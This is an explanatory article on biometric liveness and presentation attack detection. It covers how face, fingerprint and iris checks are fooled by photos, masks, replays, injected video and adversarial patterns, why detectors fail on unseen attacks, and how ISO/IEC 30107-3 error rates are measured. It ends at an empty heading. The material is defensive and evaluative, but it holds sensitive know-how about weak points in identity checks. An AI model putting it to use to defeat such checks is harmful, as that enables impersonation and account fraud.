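# Biometric liveness and presentation attack detection: testing how well it withstands attack

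## How biometric systems are deceived and where liveness checks sit

Biometric systems automatically recognise people from characteristics of their bodies or behaviour, most often the face, fingerprints or iris (the coloured ring of the eye). People use them to unlock phones, pass through border gates and open bank accounts remotely. These traits are not secret, since photos of faces are widely available online, fingers leave prints on glass, and a camera can photograph an eye. An attacker may therefore be able to show a copy to the sensor and pass as the real person. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which vendors usually sell as "liveness detection", automatically checks for such copies.

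Deception at the sensor is most dangerous when nobody is supervising. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), the framework standard from the two international bodies that set the field's vocabulary, this risk has limited the use of biometrics in unsupervised settings, especially remote ones.

### One account opening, from camera to decision

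When someone opens a bank account at home on a phone, the provider checks their identity. *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this check into three steps. The provider collects an identity document and personal details, confirms that the document is genuine and the details are correct, and then confirms that the document belongs to the applicant. When no staff take part, all three steps are automatic, and the provider controls neither the room nor the phone.

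PAD belongs to the last step. The phone's camera captures a selfie or a short video, and the PAD software analyses it for signs of a copy. Another program, the feature extractor, turns the face into a list of numbers that distinguishes it from other faces. The matcher compares this list with one from the portrait on the document and computes a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator chose beforehand, the system treats the two faces as the same person's.

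*Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, by the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, shows three checks side by side: whether the captured face is live and untampered, whether the document is authentic, and whether the face matches the one on the document. The results feed one decision. If it is favourable, the provider opens the account, sends a notice to an address it has validated and ties a login to the new identity. An impostor who gets through once therefore has a working login in someone else's name and may never have to pass the camera check again.

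The portrait on an identity document can be fraudulent, just as the selfie can. If an attacker has put their own photograph on a stolen card, the matcher correctly reports that the selfie matches the portrait, and presentation attack detection (PAD) correctly reports a living face. Only the document check can catch this fraud. Reading the card's chip gives cryptographic assurance, but *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that many remote services have no access to chip checks. ANSSI and BSI add that national law restricts these checks in some countries.

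### Why the matcher cannot do the job alone

A matcher measures how closely an image resembles the account holder, so it is working correctly when it gives a good photograph of them a high score. The score does not show whether a person was in front of the camera.

The usual accuracy figures do not measure resistance to presentation attacks. In *Identity Proofing Requirements*, NIST asks for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better when a system compares an applicant with a claimed identity. That rate covers how often the system confuses two people who each show their own face, but not how often it accepts a stranger holding up a picture of the right person. NIST therefore separately requires PAD wherever a provider collects and compares biometrics remotely.

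*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments on unprotected face matchers. With a few exceptions, the matchers accepted more than 90% of attacks with printed photographs and screen replays. The notable exception was an algorithm that also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold, so it resisted attacks partly because it was a poor matcher. Ibsen and colleagues infer that systems that perform better on genuine faces are more prone to accept copies. This is plausible because developers build matchers to ignore differences in light, camera and image quality, which are among the differences between a face and a picture of it.

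Results for masks vary more. In the older studies of three-dimensional masks covered by the same review, most algorithms accepted over 78% of attacks. Rates were much lower in a later experiment with custom silicone masks of eight people. The worse of two commercial systems accepted 28.2% of attacks when its threshold let through one stranger in 1,000, and both systems stopped the masks at one in 10,000. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a strict threshold can stop a mediocre likeness. It does little against a good one, and each tightening also turns away more genuine users.

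### Genuine presentations, attacks and species

In a bona fide presentation, a genuine user shows their own face, finger or eye to the sensor in the normal way. The part of the standard that covers testing (ISO/IEC, 2023) counts all good-faith presentations as bona fide, even those by people with little training or skill. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor an artefact or an altered human trait to make the system decide wrongly. The object or trait shown is the attack instrument, and instruments produced by the same method form an attack species.

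| Trait | Bona fide presentation | Attack instrument | Attack species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | The account holder looks into the camera | A printed photograph of the account holder | Photographs of many people, all from the same printing method |
| Finger | The owner touches the reader | An artificial finger with the owner's ridge pattern | Artificial fingers of one type with different people's ridge patterns |
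| Eye | The traveller looks into the iris camera | A patterned contact lens | Lenses of one type with different iris patterns |

Testers report errors for each species separately, because a detector that catches nearly every example of one may miss most of another.

These definitions depend on the person's intent, which presentation attack detection (PAD) cannot infer, according to ISO/IEC. For example, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST's test of face PAD software, included protective face masks among the attacks, although most people who wear one don't intend to deceive anybody. The image is the same whether or not the wearer does. Whoever designs the response to an alarm has to allow for this, and asking the person to take the mask off is a better first step than treating them as a fraudster.

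ISO/IEC treat liveness detection as a subset of presentation attack detection (PAD), because PAD must also catch live attackers, such as someone with altered fingerprints or a patterned contact lens over a real eye.

### Posing as someone else, or hiding

An attacker wants the system either to mistake them for someone else (impersonation) or to fail to recognize them (concealment, which NIST calls "evasion").

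Whether an operator must fear impersonation or evasion depends on what happens when the system finds no match. A phone stays locked, so a thief has to impersonate the owner. A watchlist system lets in anyone it does not recognise, so a person on the list only has to avoid matching their own photograph. Ngan and colleagues class gaining access to phones, buildings and bank accounts as impersonation. Their examples of evasion include entering a casino, avoiding a watchlist and enrolling a second time under another name.

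Account opening is exposed to both impersonation and concealment. Because the bank compares the applicant with an identity document, an impostor may try to pass as the document's holder. If the bank also searches its existing customers for duplicates, a person who already has an account, or who lost one for fraud, has a reason to conceal who they are. Phone users can occasionally have a reason to avoid recognition too. ISO/IEC point out that someone forced to unlock a device may want it to reject them.

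A person who successfully impersonates someone else also evades recognition as themselves, so Ngan and colleagues reused their impersonation attacks in the evasion test. But a person can also evade recognition without impersonating anyone, for example by covering their face. Ngan and colleagues evaluated detection of impersonation and evasion as separate functions, and the impersonation detectors generally did better on the same attacks. Good results at detecting impersonation in phone unlocking are therefore weak evidence that a system will detect people evading a watchlist.

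### In front of the camera, or behind it

Ngan and colleagues use "analog" for attacks that present photographs, masks or lenses to the camera. They contrast these with digital attacks, also called injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video directly into the system behind the sensor. According to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from the European standards committee CEN, the attacker replaces the sample from the capture device with another one before feature extraction begins.

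These are two of the nine points of attack on ISO/IEC's diagram of a biometric system. Kévin Carta, who edited the CEN specification, labels the others on a similar diagram. Later in the process, an attacker might override the comparison, alter the score or change the stored reference. The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks covers only the first point. It also excludes morphing, in which someone enrols an image blended to match two or more people.

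Generative models have made it easy to misplace the boundary between presentation and injection. A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new images, video or sound of a similar kind. A deepfake is an image or video that such a model has created or altered, for instance to show a person saying or doing something they never did. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen driving licence.

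Attacks are classified by where the false material enters the system, not by how the attacker produced it, so deepfakes and injection are separate matters, though people often treat them as one. A deepfake shown on a screen in front of the camera is a presentation attack, but the same video fed in behind the camera is an injection attack. An ordinary recording fed in behind the camera is also an injection attack. ANSSI and BSI apply the same division to documents. A forged card held in front of the lens is a presentation attack, while a digital image of a card inserted into the data stream is an injection attack.

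Buyers cannot judge how well a product resists injection from a test in which people hold objects up to a camera. The risk is acute on personal devices, where, as Ngan and colleagues note, software cannot readily distinguish a virtual camera from the physical one. PAD still has some value against injection, since the injected video must also look genuine to the detector. NIST accepts this but judges PAD insufficient and requires further controls, known as injection attack detection (IAD).

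### What the detector has to work with

Passive PAD analyses an image or video that the system has already captured, and the user does nothing special. Active PAD requires a response from the user, such as a blink or a turn of the head, or changes the lighting or the capture itself.

PAD methods also differ in the equipment they use. Software-based PAD analyses only the picture, often on a server far from the camera. Ngan and colleagues give the example of a passport photograph taken in a shop with an ordinary camera and checked later by the passport office. Hardware-based PAD uses a dedicated device that can capture other signals, such as depth or near-infrared light. A border agency can choose gates with these sensors, but a bank whose customers apply from home has to work with the phones they own.

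### What "robust" means

A robust detector keeps its errors low when attackers use new instruments or try repeatedly, and when the lighting, device or capture method changes. It must also accept genuine users, because rejecting everyone would stop every attack but make the system unusable.

Resistance to new attack instruments is the hardest of these requirements to test. ISO/IEC warns against assuming that error rates for one set of instruments apply to another, and says it is easy to define tens of thousands of types, or "species", of instrument for fingerprints alone. Results also depend on the attacker's skill. A different tester may have more success with the same species, and practice can raise the success rate further. A low error rate in a laboratory is therefore a result for the particular instruments and testers used.

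A small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, ten attempts give about 18%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula underestimates the chance for an attacker who learns from each refusal and overestimates it for one who keeps showing the same ineffective photograph. A per-attempt rate means little without the number of attempts the system allows.

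*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors under changed conditions, using selfies from 634 volunteers. All the volunteers were genuine users, so the study measured only wrongful rejection. Each vendor had set its product to reject about 1% of genuine users. Only one product rejected fewer than 3% on all three test phones in office light, in low light and with automatic capture. Another rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of users in low light on its worst phone.

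Howard and colleagues use "robust" in two senses. Only one product is robust in the sense that its errors stay under a fixed limit. Four are robust in the weaker sense that their errors stay fairly constant across conditions. The fixed limit is the more useful test, because an error rate can be consistent and still be too high for a bank. One of the nine detectors rejected between 24% and 44% of genuine users on its worst phone in every condition.

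## How detectors tell a living trait from a copy, and why they fail

A detector can tell a living trait from a copy only by physical differences that its sensor records. Some of these appear in an ordinary photograph, but others can be recorded only with a special light source, several seconds of video or the user's cooperation.

### The cues and what they cost

Skin reflects part of the light that reaches it. The rest enters the tissue, which scatters it and sends some back out. Paper and plastic scatter light differently, and a screen emits its own. Copying also leaves marks. A printer lays down dots, and a screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera sensor's grid to produce wavy bands called moiré patterns. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists mask edges, print texture and screen reflections among the local traces that reveal a face attack. An ordinary camera can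 record all of these without the user having to do anything extra, but blur, compression and dim light easily destroy them.

Depth separates a face from a flat picture of one. A dedicated sensor measures depth directly, for example by timing reflected light or comparing two viewpoints, while a single ordinary camera can only estimate it. Masks also have depth, so measuring it does little to detect them. Near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, helps because inks, plastics and displays can look quite different from skin under it, even when the colours look the same to the eye.

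Other cues unfold over time. Each heartbeat slightly changes the skin's colour by changing the amount of blood in it. Software can recover the pulse from video, using a technique called remote photoplethysmography, but the user must keep fairly still in steady light. Blinks, gaze and small head movements are easier to see, but also easier to copy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *AdvFAS* that early detectors built on such movements were vulnerable to replayed video, which contains them.

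Fingerprint readers can look for sweat, which spreads from the pores and changes the image of the ridges over a few seconds. Some readers use several wavelengths of light, or build a cross-section from reflected light, to look for layers of tissue under the surface. In active PAD, the system issues a challenge and looks for the change it should cause. For example, it can flash colours on the phone's screen and check how the face reflects them. If the challenge is unpredictable, a recording made beforehand will not contain the right response.

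| Cue | Equipment | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Surface texture and reflection | Ordinary camera | Nothing beyond the photograph |
| Depth | Depth sensor, for a direct measurement | Keeping a suitable distance |
| Near-infrared response | Infrared light source and camera | Little, once the device has them |
| Pulse | Ordinary video camera | Several seconds of keeping still |
| Sweat | Reader that takes successive images | A longer touch |
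| Tissue under the skin | Specialised fingerprint reader | Little extra effort, but a dearer device |
| Response to a challenge | Usually an ordinary camera and screen | Time, attention and the ability to respond |

None of these cues works against every attack. A replayed video moves, a mask has depth, and a living eye behind a patterned contact lens still reacts to light. Designers therefore combine cues, and most now use a trained network to weight them.

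### Training a two-class classifier

To train such a network, developers collect genuine presentations and attacks, label each one and let the software find what separates them. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used a very simple design that makes the steps easy to follow. They took an encoder, a network that others had already trained on a huge image collection, and left it unchanged. The encoder turns a cropped face into a list of numbers, *h*. The detector gives each number a weight, adds them up and adds a constant, which yields a score:

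*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the score *z* to *p*, the estimated probability that the presentation is bona fide. During training, the software adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to 1 for genuine faces and close to 0 for attacks, and it penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

Like the matcher, the detector accepts a presentation only when its score, here *p*, reaches a threshold. Lorenz and colleagues chose the threshold that made the two error rates equal on a separate set of development samples, then kept it for the test. Researchers in this field usually report the plain average of the two rates, called ACER or HTER, which is 50% for a detector that decides by tossing a coin.

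The weak point of this scheme is the attack class. Genuine faces vary a great deal, but each is a living face in front of a camera. Attacks include photographs, screens, masks, make-up and methods not yet invented. The training samples fix the boundary between genuine faces and the attacks that the developers happened to collect, but they don't establish on which side a new type of attack should fall. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore object to treating all attacks as one class. Their detector learns a reference point for genuine faces and measures how far each new face lies from it.

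Some indirect evidence suggests that genuine samples vary less than attacks. *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) describes adapting a detector to a new client with a handful of samples. A few genuine faces appeared to help more than a few attacks did. The researchers hypothesize that genuine faces form a more compact group, so fewer samples can represent it.

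### Shortcuts, and changes the training data did not contain

A network learns whatever separates the labels most easily, which may have nothing to do with living skin. This is called shortcut learning. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) covers two standard examples from other fields. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network can learn to recognise the water. If hair colour correlates with gender in a set of portraits, a network trained to classify gender may rely on hair colour.

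Datasets of presentation attacks can lead to the same mistake. If all the attacks in a dataset were recorded with the same printer, room and lamp, a network can do well by recognising any of the three. Test images from that dataset share those conditions, so the measured error stays low. NIST's cropped-photo results, which belong with its other tests of face systems, are also relevant to this problem.

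In *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) found what looks like a shortcut when they changed the size of the image patches that one small network examined. With smaller patches, the share of familiar attacks that passed fell from 31% to 25%, but the share for attacks absent from training rose from 48% to 68%. The researchers suspect that the network came to depend too much on fine local texture. A developer who tested only on familiar attacks would have chosen the smaller patches and ended up with the worse detector.

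Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, distinguish two kinds of change that can cause detection errors after training. In a covariate shift, the camera, background or lighting changes while the attacks stay the same. In a semantic shift, a new type of attack appears. They argue that most work on generalisation has dealt with covariate shift and assumed that the attack types stay the same. A detector in real use can face both shifts at once.

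Low light alone can make detectors reject many more genuine users. Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model across all nine commercial products and the phones they ran on. Dimming the light from office level (600 to 650 lux) to 20 lux or less multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four. They estimated that a product that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 5.4% in low light. Letting an app take the picture automatically would raise the 1.4% to 2.8% even in a well-lit room, but the lighting there was also warmer and more frontal, so automation may not account for the whole increase.

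### Leaving out an attack species, or a whole dataset

Researchers can expose these faults with a leave-one-attack-out test. They remove one attack species from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and measure how well it detects the missing one. They repeat this for every species.

Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, did this with the 14 attack types in a face dataset called SiW-Mv2. The average error over all 14 was 3.36%. For seven types, including printed photographs and silicone masks, it was 0.19%, but it reached 9.22% for replayed video, 11.57% for "funny eye" glasses and 12.49% for obfuscation, where someone disguises their face. Attackers choose which type to use, so the worst of these figures matters more to an operator than the average.

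Ibrahim and colleagues ran the same test on their own detector and got a similar mean error of 4.31%, but found a different set of weaknesses. Printed photographs, which had caused the other detector almost no trouble, produced an error of 9.88%. Obfuscation was easier to detect, at 7.47%, while the funny-eye glasses were again a problem, at 19.62%. Which attacks are hard to detect evidently depends on the detector as well as the attack, so a buyer cannot assume that one product's weaknesses apply to another.

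This design changes little besides the attack, because the genuine faces and the recording conditions still come from one collection. A cross-dataset test is harder because researchers train on one or more collections and test on another, with different people, cameras, rooms and copies. Lorenz and colleagues ran this kind of test on four well-known face collections of printed photographs and replayed video. They trained on one collection at a time and tested on each of the others, for a total of 12 pairs. They compared 24 encoders, all left unchanged, and two specialised face detectors that they trained in full.

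| Detector | Average error on the training collection's own test set | Average error on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, a very large general encoder | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, a much smaller general encoder | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| FSFM-FAS, specialised for faces | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| DeepPixBiS, a small specialised network | 3.4% | 43.1% |

A detector's ranking on familiar data barely predicts its ranking on unfamiliar data. InternViT-6B made about an eighth as many errors as the smaller encoder on familiar collections but slightly more on unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect score on familiar data should make a tester suspicious. In the most striking case, DeepPixBiS was trained on a collection called Replay-Attack and had an error of 0.0% on that collection but 47% to 61% on the other three, which is about as bad as guessing or worse.

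More training data did not always help either. Of the four collections, OULU-NPU has the most images and the greatest variety of phones, yet InternViT-6B had its highest error rates on other collections after training on it, between 39% and 49%. Lorenz and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the encoders' performance, since they adapted none of the encoders and used a single source each time.

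OULU-NPU also shows how much a test can miss when all its images come from one collection. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) describes its four standard test plans. Between training and testing, one plan changes the lighting and background, one changes the paper and displays used in the attacks, one changes the camera, and the last changes all of these. The detector by Ibrahim and colleagues had an average error of 0.17% when only the camera was new and 2.92% on the last plan. When they trained it on three collections and tested it on a fourth, the average error was 9.09%. A claim that a detector works with unseen cameras may therefore mean only that it worked with a sixth phone after training on five others from the same project.

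The iris experiment by Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero suggests that adjusting the threshold after such a change would not fully restore accuracy. With the threshold set on familiar data and left unchanged, their best network passed 31% of familiar attacks and 48% of new ones. It wrongly rejected about 32% of genuine users in both cases, so user complaints would not have revealed the problem. Even at a new threshold that balanced the two errors, each would have risen from 31% to 39%, because the scores of new attacks overlapped more with those of genuine eyes. To limit the share of new attacks that passed to 10%, the operator would have had to reject 81% of genuine users. The networks were tiny, trained on 960 images, and performed poorly even on familiar attacks, so the changes in error rates are more informative than the absolute figures.

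### Adversarial examples

Unlike an ordinary copy, an adversarial example contains changes that the attacker has computed to make a network give the wrong answer. Digital changes alter the pixels of an image file, so using them against a live system requires an injection attack. Physical changes are part of an object in front of the camera, and they have to work despite differences in light, angle and image quality.

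An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Many published success rates assume white-box access. They are useful for finding the worst outcome but overstate how often an outsider would succeed against a commercial product.

Chen and colleagues tested three face detectors in the white-box setting, using five published digital attack methods on two datasets. The success rate never fell below 71.8%, and in several combinations it was 100%. The detectors performed well on ordinary attacks, but that accuracy did not protect them from these digital ones.

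The physical tests were much smaller. When shown footage of glasses with a pattern computed to fool a different detector, one detector flagged only 20% of the images as attacks. The same detector caught 93% of masks and patches computed to fool a face matcher. An object that defeats the matcher does not necessarily defeat PAD, and an attacker who wants to impersonate someone has to get past both.

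The glasses result suggests that keeping a network secret offers limited protection, because an attack computed against one network can work on another. For this reason, *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) treats black-box attacks as the major practical threat.

The standard defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data, but this can make a detector much worse at classifying ordinary images. One of Chen and colleagues' networks originally classified 91% of ordinary images and 22% of adversarial ones correctly. After this training it got almost every adversarial image right but only 25% of the ordinary ones. Their own method, which adds a second output that learns to correct the first, scored 87% and 92% on the two kinds of image. However, it caught only 78% of the masks and patches meant for the matcher, fewer than the unprotected detector.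 When the attacker could also target the correcting part, accuracy averaged over ordinary and adversarial images fell but stayed at 70% or more. The experiments date from 2023 and are a poor guide to the exact rates for current products, but they give a buyer reason to ask for ordinary and adversarial results side by side.

### How much the proposed remedies have gained

Foundation models, large networks that developers train on very broad data and reuse for many tasks, have brought the largest measured improvements in face PAD, but only when adapted. In Ibrahim and colleagues' cross-dataset test, the foundation model DINOv3 had an average error of 24.6% without adaptation. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters, cut this to 10.9%, and the rest of their method cut it to 9.1%. Their largest model did worse than the middle-sized one, with an error of 11.4%.

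Yusuf and colleagues, who adapted CLIP in a similar way, reached an average error of 3.7% on the same four collections. Their new training method contributed little, since ordinary training for the same length of time gave 4.0%. The choice of training data mattered more. Training on one source collection instead of three raised the average error to 11.4%, while adding the large and varied CelebA-Spoof collection to the three lowered it to 2.4%.

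These figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Yusuf and colleagues used labelled samples from the target collection to choose which version of the trained model to test. An operator has no labelled samples of an attack that nobody has tried yet. When they trained the detector on three of the older collections and tested it on CelebA-Spoof, it passed 11.3% of attacks and rejected 10.2% of genuine faces. These error rates are a real improvement on earlier methods but still far too high for a bank. The gains may not carry over to other traits, since Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* that low-rank adaptation often made iris detection worse on unseen attack types.

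One-class training addresses the open-ended attack class by using no attack images. The network learns what genuine faces look like and treats departures as suspicious. *SLIP* (Huang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) supplemented the genuine faces with written descriptions of covered faces, and compared this method with two detectors from 2023 trained on both genuine and attack images. In the tests with the larger training sets, the one-class method's average error on unseen masks was 17.7%, against 34.5% and 36.5% for the two-class detectors. On unseen prints it was 25.8%, against 38.6% and 40.1%. With less training data, it had no advantage on prints.

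One-class detectors give up accuracy on familiar attacks. On the OULU-NPU test with new lighting and backgrounds, Huang and colleagues' one-class detector had an average error of 14.6%, compared with 1.7% for Ibrahim and colleagues' two-class detector. *Self-supervised Feature Disentanglement and Augmentation Network for One-class Face Anti-spoofing* (2025) describes this trade-off as typical of the field. One-class detectors make more sense as a second check alongside two-class detectors than as a replacement for them, at least at these error rates.

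A system can also check a detector's result with another detector or another kind of sensor. Research on multi-sensor systems, like NIST's tests of fused face detectors, suggests that this helps. *FMA-Net* (2026), a face detector that combines several types of image, had an average error of 0.37% on flexible masks after training without them, 0.24% on paper masks, and zero on prints and fake heads. A fake has to resemble a real face on every sensor at once, which is a good physical reason to expect a benefit. However, the training and test data came from the same collection, so the figures do not measure performance on a different device.

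Wider training can extend a detector to digital forgeries. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports that one small model detected both physical attacks and digital forgeries with an average error of 2.10% in an international challenge. This result supports combining the two tasks, but the average does not isolate errors on forgery methods or attack species missing from the training data.

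Randomised challenges are the hardest remedy to measure because the benchmarks above consist of stored images and videos, and a person in a recording cannot respond to a request that the system generates during the test. To measure the gain, a tester needs to run the same detector with and without the challenge on live volunteers and attackers, and count the genuine users who fail or give up. There is good reason to expect an unpredictable challenge to stop a recording made in advance, but less reason if the attacker can produce a response on the spot. A low error rate on stored video is not evidence for or against the challenge's effectiveness.

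## Measuring errors under the ISO standard

Testers can report errors in the same terms whether they use stored video or live volunteers. Those terms are defined in ISO/IEC 30107-3, Part 3 of the standard on presentation attack detection, whose second edition appeared in January 2023. The Czech national edition, ISO/IEC (2024), contains the same rules for calculating and reporting errors.

### What the standard covers and leaves out

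ISO/IEC (2023) sets out how to assess a PAD mechanism and report the results, and it classifies the known types of attack. It does not standardise detectors, describe countermeasures in detail or assess the security of a whole system. It covers only attacks at the capture device, not injection attacks.

The standard also sets no maximum error rate; certification schemes and regulators choose their own limits. An evaluation conforms to ISO/IEC 30107-3 if the tester planned, carried out and reported it as the standard requires. A detector can do poorly in a conformant test, so a buyer who reads "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" on a data sheet still has to ask for the error rates.

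The error rates a tester can measure depend on what the product outputs. Some products return the detector's decision or score. Others show only whether they captured a sample, so the tester cannot tell whether a refusal came from PAD or from an ordinary image-quality check. A complete system also includes the matcher.

| What the tester can observe | Error rate for attacks | Error rate for genuine users |
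|---|---|---|
| The detector's decision or score | APCER | BPCER |
| Only whether the device captures a usable sample | Attack presentation acquisition rate (APAR) | Failure to acquire, or failure to enrol |
| The whole system's decision to accept or reject | IAPAR, for impersonation | False reject rate (FRR) |

These rates are not interchangeable. A phone that rejects 95 of 100 copies has an IAPAR of 5%, but its detector may have passed many more copies that the matcher then rejected.

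### APCER and BPCER

APCER is the share of attacks of one species that the detector passes as bona fide. To calculate it, ISO/IEC give every presentation a result, *Res*, which is 1 if the detector classifies the presentation as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as bona fide. For *n* attack presentations of one species:

APCER = 1 − (*Res*₁ + *Res*₂ + … + *Res*ₙ) / *n*

BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that the detector flags as attacks. With the same coding, and with *n* now the number of genuine presentations:

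BPCER = (*Res*₁ + *Res*₂ + … + *Res*ₙ) / *n*

If a detector catches 188 of 200 printed photographs, its APCER for that species is 1 − 188/200, or 6%. If it flags 10 of 1,000 genuine users as attacks, its BPCER is 1%.

Papers sometimes use the standard's names for different quantities. *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019) defines APCER with the same sum but divides by the total number of attacks, which matches the standard's APCER only if the test has a single species. *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) takes the worst rate among the attack types, which is closer to how the standard is meant to be used, and then averages it with BPCER.

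Researchers usually average APCER and BPCER, but a report that does so does not conform to the standard. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on iris detection, still gives the average for comparison with earlier work, although the standard has deprecated it. The average hides which kind of error a detector makes. A detector that misses 1% of attacks and flags 9% of genuine users has an average error of 5%, and so does one that misses 9% and flags 1%. A bank worried about fraud would prefer the first detector, and an airport worried about queues would prefer the second.

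### When the system does not respond

Sometimes a sensor does not react, or the software fails to process an image. ISO/IEC require testers to report these cases separately, as the attack presentation non-response rate (APNRR) for each species and the bona fide presentation non-response rate (BPNRR). Testers must define a non-response beforehand, for example as no image within five seconds, and state when it counts as a classification error.

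How a tester counts non-responses can change the reported error rate. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 1,000 genuine users as attacks and gives no response for another 20. Its BPCER is 5% if non-responses count as false alarms, and 3.1% if the tester leaves them out and divides by 980. Ngan and colleagues treated every failure to process an image as a detected attack with the highest possible score. Under their rule, a program that often crashes gets a lower APCER but a higher BPCER, so failing to process difficult images gives it no overall advantage.

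A high non-response rate for attacks can be good for the operator. ISO/IEC point out that an attacker may learn something about the detector from a refusal, but learns less from no response. For genuine users, a non-response is another failed attempt, even if the report calls it something else.

### Why the worst species matters more than the average

Imagine a test with three attack species:

| Species | Attacks shown | Attacks missed | APCER |
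|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| All together | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% |

The pooled rate of 2.6% applies to an attacker who picks instruments in the same proportions as the laboratory did. An attacker who finds out about species C will use only that species and will succeed about 13% of the time. The laboratory could also halve the pooled rate to 1.3% without changing the detector, by adding another 1,000 attacks of species A, if the detector caught them all.

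For this reason, ISO/IEC recommends using the highest APCER among the species within a given attack potential, which is a graded estimate of what an attack requires of the attacker. It adds that attackers may also use instruments nobody tested, so the highest observed rate is a safer guide than the average. The highest rate can be too pessimistic for attackers who know less than the laboratory and choose an instrument at random or because it is easy to make.

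A pooled rate can rank two products in the wrong order. In an example from the standard's introduction, one system detects 90% of attacks from ten species and another detects 85%. The first catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, while the second catches 85% from each. For most security purposes the first system is worse, because anyone who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. It would be better only if the operator could keep that species out by other means, such as a guard.

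Real products also detect some kinds of attack much better than others. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces as attacks, one algorithm that Ngan and colleagues tested missed none of the ordinary photograph and replay attacks but missed 42% of the attacks in each of two other categories.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, limits both figures. For remote face checks, its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) allow an IAPAR of at most 7% for any one species and require less than 4% across all species. If the numbers in the table above were whole-system results, the product would meet the pooled limit but fail on species C.

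### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector that accepts a presentation when its score reaches the threshold examines 200 printed photographs and 1,000 genuine faces, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Attacks passed | APCER | Genuine faces flagged | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 of 200 | 12% | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12 of 200 | 6% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 200 | 2% | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
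| 0.9 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

A higher threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more genuine users. The detector is the same in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an APCER of 0.5% or a BPCER of 0.4%, but no customer could have both. For this reason, ID R&D, which sells face liveness software, warns that either figure alone can mislead. FIDO's rules prevent this by requiring the vendor to set one threshold for the whole test.

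APCER at 1% BPCER is the share of attacks that get through when the threshold flags 1% of genuine presentations. Here it is 6%. Ngan and colleagues use this figure for services such as automatic border gates, where nearly everyone is genuine and each false alarm takes up staff time. They report the reverse, BPCER at 1% APCER, for services such as bank accounts, where a missed attack is expensive.

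The ISO/IEC standard allows a report to give the BPCER at a fixed APCER as a single result, named after the APCER. BPCER20 is the BPCER when one attack in 20, or 5%, gets through. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) also uses BPCER10, for an APCER of 10%. A larger number in the name therefore means a stricter setting.

A detection error trade-off (DET) plot shows a detector's error rates across the whole range of thresholds as a curve. ISO/IEC put APCER on the horizontal axis and BPCER on the vertical one, so the best detectors' curves lie towards the bottom left. Such plots often use logarithmic scales, which spread out the curves crowded into that corner.

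Two detectors' error curves can cross, so which detector is better depends on the threshold. On one undisclosed attack type in NIST's impersonation test, an algorithm from the company iProov flagged 6.9% of genuine faces when 1% of attacks got through, the best result of any algorithm. When the threshold was set so that it flagged only 1% of genuine faces, it was not among the ten best, so it missed about 47% of attacks or more. The leading algorithm at that setting missed 7%. A bank and an airport that prioritize different error rates may therefore need different products.

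An operator has to set the threshold before the users arrive, so *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) sets it for a 1% BPCER on data separate from the test data. The test can then show whether the BPCER misses that target. If the tester instead chose the threshold from the test results, the BPCER would be 1% by construction.

### How much a clean result proves

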